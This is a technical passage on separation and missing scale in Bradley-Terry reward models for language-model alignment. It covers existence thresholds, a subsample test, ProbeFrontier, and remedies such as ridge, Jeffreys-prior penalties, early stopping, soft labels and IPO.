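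*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies classical theory to the last layer of a small network to choose which pairs to label. The theory gives each pair an information value proportional to p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the predicted probability of one verdict. It assumes a finite maximum likelihood estimate with approximately Gaussian error. Each round added between 125 and 1,000 labels, and an embedding with thousands of entries can separate 125 pairs whatever the verdicts, which leaves no finite estimate. In the early rounds, p̂(1 − p̂) therefore depends on when training stopped. It is 0.045 for a score gap of 3 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10.

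The method still ranked responses better than the alternatives did with the same number of labels. Several of the alternatives trained unstably, and their results varied widely between random seeds. Separation may have contributed to the instability, but the choice of pairs may have as well.

### Heads with more features than data

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) combines hidden states from several layers into 30,720 features for Qwen3-4B and 49,152 for Qwen3-8B. It fits five linear probes to 18,800 responses, so features outnumber responses (p > n) in both cases. The weights do not have to diverge, because the probes predict numerical scores from two teacher models instead of preferences. As long as those scores lie inside the probes' range, finite weights can match them, but the fit is not unique.

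*Multi-Head ProbeRM* uses 95,017 preference pairs in an earlier training stage. Fitting a Bradley-Terry head to those pairs with the same features would give κ = 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.52 for the larger one. At κ = 0.52, the pairs would almost surely be separable even if the verdicts were random.

Sparse autoencoders also raise the number of features. They represent a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a much larger dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such features and trains it with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. A linear reward on 16,384 features would have κ = 0.20 if fitted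 to the 81,973 pairs of the Skywork set.

The second paper compares only 2,000 texts, half with a high automated reward and half with a low one. If their feature vectors are linearly independent, some direction separates the two halves however the texts are labeled, so finding one would not be evidence about reasoning quality. The paper does not fit a linear reward head, so it does not show whether separation occurs in practice, but its dimensions show how easily separation could arise.

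Comparing κ with the threshold is also less reliable for these features because many of them are active in only a few texts, which is the rare-feature problem described earlier. If hundreds of features each differ in only five pairs, the data will almost certainly be separable.

*SparseRM* (2025) reduces the number of features by identifying directions relevant to preferences. The ℓ₁ penalty also reduces the number of features, and with 800 pairs, Yao and colleagues' penalized model kept about 92 of its 2,048 weights. The threshold formula does not apply with p = 92, because the fit used the verdicts to select those features. For 92 features fixed in advance, the probability of separating 800 coin-flip verdicts is about 2⁻³⁹⁵. But there are about 2⁵³⁷ ways to choose 92 features from 2,048, so on average about 2¹⁴² of those choices would separate the verdicts.

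### Fully trained reward models

Reports of overfitting come mostly from reward models in which every layer is trainable. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch because the validation loss clearly rose in later ones. The model overfit even faster when they shuffled all comparisons together, because one response, ranked against up to eight others, could take part in eight updates.

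In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) also found that reward models deteriorate after one epoch. They attribute this to how the standard loss behaves on long-tailed data, where many responses appear in very few comparisons. The problem they describe is a form of separation, the same one that affects undefeated items in a league. It is weaker when responses share features, because the same weights must also fit many other comparisons.

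A rising validation loss is poor evidence of separation because it also occurs when a finite fit exists. With κ = 0.2 and γ = √5 again, the true reward has an average validation loss of 0.43, and a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. The finite maximum likelihood fit has a loss of 0.68, although it ranks 74% of new pairs correctly. Dividing its weights by about 2.1 would lower the loss to 0.53. If training starts from zero, the validation loss can therefore fall at first and then rise sharply as the weights approach the finite optimum.

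Kirin found that position bias can also make accuracy appear to collapse. In the first version of the study, a network with 4.7 million parameters on top of frozen hidden states seemed to reach 95.2% test accuracy after two epochs and fall to 62.4% after five. The test had always presented the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favour the first position, so the apparent fall came from this bias disappearing. Averaged over both orders, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3% and never fell.

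The same network had about 94 parameters for each of its 50,000 training pairs, yet its training accuracy after five epochs was only 70%. A high ratio of parameters to pairs therefore need not produce a near-perfect fit in an ordinary run. The network might still be able to separate the data, since its accuracy might have risen with more training.

Validation loss can also fail to predict how well a reward model will perform in use. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models with 44 million parameters for five epochs each. Their validation losses differed only slightly, and the differences did not predict which models were vulnerable to overoptimization, where a higher learned reward comes with worse responses. The model with the highest loss did not have this problem, while some with lower losses did.

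In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every vertex of a graph once and return to the start. The model correctly ranked 98.0% of test pairs and all training pairs. Because its last layer is linear, the training pairs are separable, so the likelihood has no finite maximizer.

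This result shows that separation is compatible with excellent generalization. But it is weak evidence about human preferences, because a fixed mathematical rule determined every label. Razin and colleagues also trained an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much training has raised its probability. That model also fitted every training pair, but its score is not proportional to the weights of any one layer, so scaling up a layer need not increase the likelihood.

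Hidden-state norms are another indirect clue. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong et al., 2025) identifies excessive spread in these norms as the main source of overoptimization in models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. A score is the product of the last layer's weights and the hidden state, so full training can widen the score gaps by increasing the norm of either one. In the frozen model that Kirin studied, the preferred reply had the larger norm in only 52.9% of pairs, so norms carried little information about preferences before reward training.

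On separable data, the norms of the weights, the hidden states or both would grow without limit unless normalization layers constrain them. But the norms also have to grow when the optimum is finite and requires large score gaps, and a training run of one or two epochs is too short to distinguish the two cases.

### A test on subsamples

A direct test needs only a preference dataset, a frozen model and a solver for linear programs. It takes growing random subsamples and records the size at which separation ends:

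1. Compute the difference vectors and the rank of the matrix they form, and use that rank as p.
2. For each of a range of sizes between about p and 6p, draw several dozen subsamples and solve the linear program on each.
3. Find the size at which half the subsamples have a finite fit, and divide p by that size to get the observed threshold.
4. Repeat the procedure with whole prompts instead of individual pairs, and again with random verdicts.
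5. Compare the observed threshold with h(γ), using a value of γ estimated from other information.

Kirin's corrections illustrate several pitfalls in the first step. The first version included each difference vector twice, once with its sign and label reversed. The two rows impose the same constraint, so counting both would make κ look half as large as it is. The second version cut long conversations at the end, which for some pairs removed the only part where the two texts differed. As a result, 8.1% of the held-out pairs had identical inputs and a difference vector of zero, which constrains nothing and should not count toward n.

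Kirin's features also average the hidden states over the tokens of each input. Because the two replies differ in length, the conversation they share does not cancel exactly in the difference vectors. Directions that mostly describe the prompt therefore remain and count toward the rank.

Random verdicts are the most useful control because Cover's formula gives the point at which separation should end, 2p pairs. If separation ends much later, the data probably contain repeated vectors, rare features or numerical errors. Shuffling the label column changes nothing in a file where every label is "chosen", so the analyst has to multiply each difference vector by +1 or −1 at random. For rankings, the analyst can randomly reorder the responses to each prompt, and the threshold should then be K − H_K weights per prompt.

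When a dataset contains several pairs per prompt, the separation threshold depends on whether individual pairs or whole prompts are sampled. Suppose annotators have ranked nine responses at random for each of a very large number of prompts, and the model has 4,096 weights. A random sample of individual pairs would rarely include two from the same prompt, so the data would stop being separable near 8,192 pairs. A sample of whole prompts would include all 36 pairs from each ranking, and the data would remain separable up to about 23,900 pairs. The second threshold applies to a team that trains on complete rankings.

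The table gives the Gaussian theory's predictions for Kirin's features. The lower end of each range is based on γ estimated from the linear fit's held-out accuracy, and the upper end on γ estimated from the 63% agreement rate. The first row covers the 512 directions in which the hidden states vary most. A linear fit on those directions reached 62.5% accuracy, slightly better than a fit on all 2,048 features.

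| Features | κ with all 32,000 pairs | Pairs at which separation should end | Same, with random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.016 | 1,100 to 1,260 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 0.064 | 4,300 to 5,100 | 4,096 |
| 8,192 | 0.256 | 17,200 to 20,200 | 16,384 |

The test with 512 features would take little compute, and the 32,000 pairs would provide about 25 disjoint subsamples. It would also be sensitive enough to detect the weak signal. At 1,100 pairs, about half of the subsamples with real verdicts should be separable if the lower estimate of γ is right, compared with only about 1% of those with random verdicts. Sun and colleagues' embeddings would suit a similar test with known label noise.

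If separation ends before the predicted range of sample sizes, annotators may be contradicting the reward on pairs with wide gaps, as happens with random labelling errors. If it ends after that range, likely causes are filtered labels, rare features and overlapping comparisons. Simulating verdicts on the real features, as described earlier, can narrow this down. If the simulated verdicts match the theory and the real ones do not, the labels are the cause. It also helps to test for complete separation on its own. If complete separation ends at the expected size but quasi-complete separation continues, a few rare features are probably the cause.

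### ProbeFrontier

Sur and Candès use the same procedure in reverse to estimate γ. Their method, ProbeFrontier, starts with a dataset that has a finite fit and draws smaller and smaller subsamples, which raises p/n, until about half of them are separable. The value of p/n at that point estimates h(γ), and inverting the curve gives γ. The analyst then solves the three equations for the fitted weights, using this γ and the κ of the full dataset, to get the inflation factor and noise level needed to correct the fit.

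For example, suppose Kirin's 2,048 features stopped being separable at about 4,670 pairs. The observed threshold would be 0.439, which corresponds to γ = 1. At the full dataset's κ of 0.064, Chen and Mazumdar's approximation then predicts that an unpenalized fit would have a weight vector about 22% too long.

ProbeFrontier suits preference data because it does not need repeated labels or knowledge of the true weights. It measures the part of the signal that a linear reward can use, so missing features do not bias it the way they bias estimates based on agreement. But when preferences are weak, the curve h is nearly flat, so the estimate of γ is sensitive to small changes in where separation ends. If separation ended at 4,330 pairs instead of 4,670, a difference of 7%, the estimate would fall from 1 to about 0.6.

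The method also relies on the Gaussian threshold being correct. On real data, unusual features, repeated prompts and labelling errors all shift the point where separation ends, and ProbeFrontier's estimate of γ would change to account for the whole shift. An analyst therefore can't test the threshold against that estimate, which would agree with it by construction. A better check is to use the estimate to predict something else, such as the held-out accuracy or calibration of an unpenalized fit to all the pairs, and see whether the prediction holds.

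If the full dataset is separable, subsampling cannot reveal where separation ends. Under the Gaussian model, separability then shows only that h(γ) is probably no higher than the dataset's κ. This gives a lower bound on γ if κ is below 1/2, but no information about γ if κ is above 1/2.

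## What oversized weights do to a policy, and how to keep them finite

Once a team has a reward model, it trains the language model (the policy π) to earn more reward without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The standard objective for a prompt x is

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response from π, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

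π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that π* maximizes the objective, because the objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π ‖ π*). The reward appears in π* only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c.

For example, a team trains a reward model by gradient descent on the completely separated data with difference vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,2), so the weights never converge. A new prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A is more detailed than B by 0.5 and less polite by 0.2, and the reference policy gives A 10% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy depends heavily on how long the team trained the reward model.

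| Steps of reward training | Reward of A minus reward of B | Optimal policy gives A | Best of four gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1.84 | 41% | 34% |
| 10⁶ | 3.91 | 85% | 34% |
| 10⁹ | 5.99 | 98% | 34% |

All three reward models rank every training pair correctly and prefer A to B. They differ almost entirely in scale.

The last column is for best-of-n selection, which samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It uses only the ordering of the rewards, so their scale makes no difference. It also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, because a response must be among the n samples to be chosen.

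Best-of-n chooses the same response after scaling only if all the weights grow by the same factor. Under quasi-complete separation, some weights converge while others diverge, so the ranking of responses changes during training. If only the politeness weight diverges, best-of-n eventually chooses the most polite response, even if it is only slightly more polite than the others. Adding a second score to the reward, such as a safety rating, also makes the scale of the weights matter.

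### When the scale causes trouble

A team that tunes β by looking at the resulting policy corrects for a constant scale error without knowing it. In the InstructGPT example, where the predicted weights were 10% too long, the error has the same effect as setting β 9% too small. The danger is greater when a team retrains its reward model for longer, or on a cleaner dataset, and keeps the old β.

Some teams standardize the rewards. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. If the KL penalty comes after this step, any scale factor common to all the rewards cancels. But standardizing doesn't help when a single weight is too large, and it stretches a batch of nearly equal rewards to the same spread as any other batch.

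Small changes in a very confident prediction can also cause large changes in other predictions. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) compares two Bradley-Terry models that both give response k a 2% chance of beating response j. The first model gives response i a 99.99% chance of beating k, and the second gives it 98.01%. For i against j, the first model predicts 99.5% by the paper's formula (the paper prints 96%), and the second predicts about 50%. On separable data, the same training run can produce both kinds of model, because training longer raises 98% to 99.99% with little change in the loss.

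### Direct preference optimization on separable data

For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, is

−log σ(β·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β·log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)]).

Suppose the policy is log-linear, meaning π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,y)). The normalizing constants cancel in the DPO loss, leaving log(1 + exp(−βθ·d)). This is the linear Bradley-Terry loss with w = βθ, so DPO has the same existence threshold.

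If the data overlap, the solution is the maximum likelihood weight vector divided by β, and DPO gives the same policy as RLHF with the fitted linear reward. If the data are separable, no finite θ is optimal. Under complete separation, gradient descent drives the policy towards the highest-scoring response to each prompt (barring ties). A larger β slows this, since θ grows like log(t)/β, but does not change the limit.

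Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three actions, one free parameter per action and a single comparison of each pair. Action a beat b and c, and b beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds, and DPO always converged to choosing a, the undefeated action, whatever the value of β. If c had beaten a, the results would have formed a cycle, and DPO would have returned the reference policy.

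This can happen even when real preferences are not deterministic. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all prefer it 51% of the time. If each response has its own parameter, a response that has lost and never won ends up with probability zero.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less vulnerable in practice because developers regularize the reward model and so underfit it. This argument depends on how developers train the model, not on the objective. RLHF with a linear reward model trained to convergence on separable data would produce the same deterministic policy, and a DPO run that stops early has a finite θ.

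Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. For the log-linear policy, it minimizes

Σ (θ·dᵢ − 1/(2β))².

IPO uses least squares, which always has a finite solution, even when the data are separable, so β controls the policy again. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

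The drawback is that IPO no longer estimates log-odds. If one response beats another with probability q, IPO's log-ratio for the pair is (2q − 1)/(2β), so win rates of 90% and 99.9% lead to similar policies, although their log-odds are 2.2 and 6.9. The target is also set by convention, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses 1/β in the IPO loss instead of 1/(2β), which doubles the log-ratio for the same β.

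Other losses differ in whether they keep decreasing as the gap grows. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* describes DPO, IPO and six related methods as different losses on the same comparisons. One of them, SLiC-HF, uses a hinge loss, which is zero once a gap exceeds a fixed margin, so finite weights can minimize it on completely separated data. Two other methods put a margin inside the logistic loss, but the shifted loss still decreases as the gap grows, so no finite weights minimize it on such data.

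Later work found limits to IPO too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses it as a convex optimization problem in which each response's reward is its average win rate against sampled rivals, so the solution depends on the choice of rivals. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that training on HH-RLHF with either DPO or IPO clearly reduced performance on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH, three benchmarks unrelated to those preferences. Separation can't be the whole explanation, since IPO's loss has a finite target. Both losses constrain only the responses in the dataset. The paper's own method adds a separate penalty for leaving the reference policy, and it avoided the decline.

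### Penalties and bounds on the weights

A ridge penalty adds the squared length of the weight vector to the loss:

minimize Σ log(1 + exp(−w·dᵢ)) + (λ/2)·|w|².

For every λ > 0, the penalized objective has exactly one minimizer. The objective equals n log 2 at w = 0, so any minimizer must satisfy |w|² ≤ 2n log 2/λ. A minimizer exists because the objective is continuous and the search can be limited to this ball, and it is unique because the penalty makes the objective strictly convex.

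*The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) extends the three equations of Sur and Candès to ridge fits with Gaussian features, including cases where the unpenalized fit doesn't exist. A larger ridge penalty λ reduces both the average ratio of fitted to true weights and the random error. For each ratio of data to weights, some λ minimizes the mean squared error. Simulations with 250 features and γ = 1 matched the theory.

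But the best λ depends on the signal strength, which the team usually doesn't know. In the completely separated three-comparison example, λ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 give weight vectors of length 2.6, 5.0 and 7.7. The three verdicts provide no evidence for any of these lengths over a longer one.

A norm bound, |w| ≤ R, also guarantees a finite solution, because it confines the search to a ball. If the data are separable, the solution has length exactly R, since moving further along a separating direction would reduce the loss. In that case, the team sets the scale of the reward by choosing R.

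The Jeffreys-prior penalty has no strength to choose. It maximizes

ℓ(w) + ½·log det(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·dᵢdᵢᵀ), where pᵢ = σ(w·dᵢ).

The determinant measures how much information the comparisons give about the weights. As w grows in any direction, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) goes to zero for every pair whose gap grows, and the remaining pairs can't span the whole space. So the determinant goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity, which means very large weights are never optimal. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz cite a 2021 proof by Kosmidis and Firth that the solution is finite whenever the design has full rank. Unlike ridge, the method gives equivalent answers if the team rescales or mixes the features.

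Below the existence threshold, the Jeffreys fit has almost the right scale. Above it, the weights come out too small. From simulations at 100 combinations of settings, each with 2,000 observations, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz conjectured a correction. Without an intercept, the average ratio of fitted to true weights above the threshold is approximately

κ^(−1.17)·γ^(−1.05),

and dividing by this ratio should restore the scale. No one has proved this, but the formula explained 99% of the variation among the settings used to fit it.

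However, the correction needs an outside estimate of γ. For MultiPref with 4,096 features, κ is 0.56, and the formula gives a ratio of 0.79 if γ is 2.4 and 0.36 if γ is 5. Computation is less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Sur and Candès reported that a fit with 2,000 observations and 400 features took about two and a half hours, but Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz needed less than two minutes with up to 1,100 features.

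Some developers add a reward-centering penalty, such as the square of r(x,a) + r(x,b), to keep scores near zero. This fixes the arbitrary constant in the reward but not necessarily the scale, since the penalty is zero for scores of 3 and −3 and also for 30 and −30. With frozen features, the penalty guarantees a finite fit if the summed feature vectors of the pairs span the whole space, because it then works like a ridge penalty. If it applies only to the average score of the dataset, it restricts a single direction and the weights can diverge in the others. If the whole network is trained, it might learn to give the two responses in each pair opposite scores, which would make the penalty zero at any scale.

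### Stopping early

Stopping gradient descent early always keeps the weights finite, because they are finite after any finite number of steps. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that early stopping can also give good probabilities. In a well-specified model with more weights than observations, the log loss on new data approaches the best possible value if training stops at the right time, but grows without limit if training continues.

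Stopping early also helps the ranking. Wu and colleagues prove that early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many samples to reach a low error rate in their setting, while any method that fits every training label can need exponentially many. They also bound the distance between early-stopped weights and ridge solutions, so stopping earlier acts much like a larger λ.

The right time to stop training depends on the true reward, the step size and the optimizer. A team can find it with held-out loss, but a fixed rule such as "one epoch" gives weights of a different scale whenever the dataset or learning rate changes.

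### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the verdict with a probability q that the first response is better. The loss for a pair with score gap g becomes

−q·log σ(g) − (1 − q)·log σ(−g).

If q is strictly between 0 and 1, this loss goes to infinity as g goes to plus or minus infinity. As with contradictory labels, a separating direction would have to leave the pair's gap at zero. If every label is soft and the difference vectors span the space, there is a unique finite fit.

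*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers labels that equal the true probabilities, q = σ(w*·x). It proves that if n > p and the design has full rank, w* is the unique minimizer of the loss, because the gradient is zero at w* and the loss is strictly convex. A linear model with 4,096 weights would therefore need just over 4,096 such labels to recover the reward, including its scale. With ordinary verdicts and γ = 2.4, it needs about 13,000 pairs just to have a finite fit.

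Ghosh and colleagues also bound the excess loss of methods that learn from verdicts alone. If only s of the p true weights are nonzero, any method that treats all directions alike, including early-stopped gradient descent and ridge, has an excess loss of at least order p/n. A method that favours sparse weights can reach order s·log(p)/n.

People rarely provide exact probabilities, though. Vote shares are a noisy substitute, and with three votes per pair many shares will still be 0 or 1. Another model can supply probabilities, but then the fitted reward takes on that model's scale, even if that scale is wrong.

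Label smoothing softens every label without new information. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, study the version that replaces a label y of 0 or 1 with αy + (1 − α)/2. This is equivalent to adding a particular prior on the weights, and ordinary logistic regression software can fit it. They examine the previously proposed α = 1/(1 + κ), which at κ = 0.56 turns every verdict into an 82% preference, corresponding to a score gap of 1.5.

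The smoothed estimates are always finite but often much too small. For most combinations of κ and γ that Sterzinger and Kosmidis simulated, the estimates were practically useless for recovering the true weights. A rescaling from their theory corrected the average size, but it depends on γ, as the Jeffreys correction does.

### Ties and graded preferences

Annotators can also report ties or degrees of preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) converts five grades, from "worse" to "better", into the labels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the paper's experiments, finer grades improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of data, as did including some ties.

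The extreme grades are still hard labels, so a finite fit isn't guaranteed. But each tie or "slightly better" removes a dimension from the space of separating directions. In MultiPref, about 2,600 comparisons are ties. If the other verdicts were coin flips and the vectors were in general position, a finite fit would be possible with up to about 3,600 weights without the ties and about 6,200 with them. Real preferences lower both limits, but ties could still determine whether a model with 4,096 weights has a finite fit.

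Using graded labels requires an assumption about what the grades mean. Liu and colleagues require the average label to equal the share of people who prefer the first response, and suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. If annotators use the phrase to mean something else, the model still learns a reward gap of log 3 ≈ 1.1 for it, and the reward has the wrong scale.

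Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid fixed values by learning the score thresholds between grades along with the reward. They prove that if some model puts every training pair in its correct grade, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. They add a squared penalty on the thresholds and say it ensures a finite solution, but if every pair has the top grade and the rewards rank every pair correctly, the rewards can still grow forever while the thresholds stay fixed. The penalty works when enough pairs have intermediate grades, because those pairs' scores must stay between two thresholds.

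In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the graded model made 282 ranking errors on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. The average score gap on each model's errors was also smaller, at 0.5 instead of 3.8. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as much better calibration, but a smaller reward scale would also shrink it. The lower error count is better evidence because it doesn't depend on scale.

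### Finding the missing scale

The remedies can give very different results on the same data. Suppose that in each of ten pairs, the preferred response scores 1 higher on a feature and the two responses are otherwise the same. The last column gives the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response with the feature against one without it.

| Method | Fitted weight | Change in odds at β = 1 |
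|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | no finite value | unlimited |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 5 times |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 5.2 | 190 times |
| Jeffreys prior | 3.0 | 21 times |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | 2.9 | 19 times |
| Gradient descent, 1,000 steps of size 1 | 9.2 | about 10,000 times |
| "Slightly better" (0.75) for every pair | 1.1 | 3 times |

The ten verdicts aren't enough to distinguish a true weight of 3.0 from one of 9.2. Ten wins in a row have a probability of 63% at 3.0 and 99.9% at 9.2, so both weights are plausible, although they lead to very different policies. Adding a penalty selects one of the plausible values, but the selection depends on the penalty and not on the verdicts alone.

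A team can put scores on a common scale by keeping the direction of the weight vector and fitting a single multiplier to held-out comparisons. This is a logistic regression with one weight, so it has a finite solution if the direction ranks at least one held-out pair correctly and at least one incorrectly. For γ = √5 and κ just past the threshold, the model misranks about a third of new pairs, so even 100 held-out pairs will almost certainly include both kinds. The calibrated score gaps would have a standard deviation of about 1, less than half the true 2.24, because a direction with that many errors doesn't justify more confidence.

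A single multiplier can't shrink one oversized weight without shrinking all the others. To correct that weight alone, the team needs comparisons in which the feature conflicts with something else people value, such as a polite answer that omits a useful detail against a blunt one that includes it. Once annotators disagree about such pairs, their choices show how much they value the feature.
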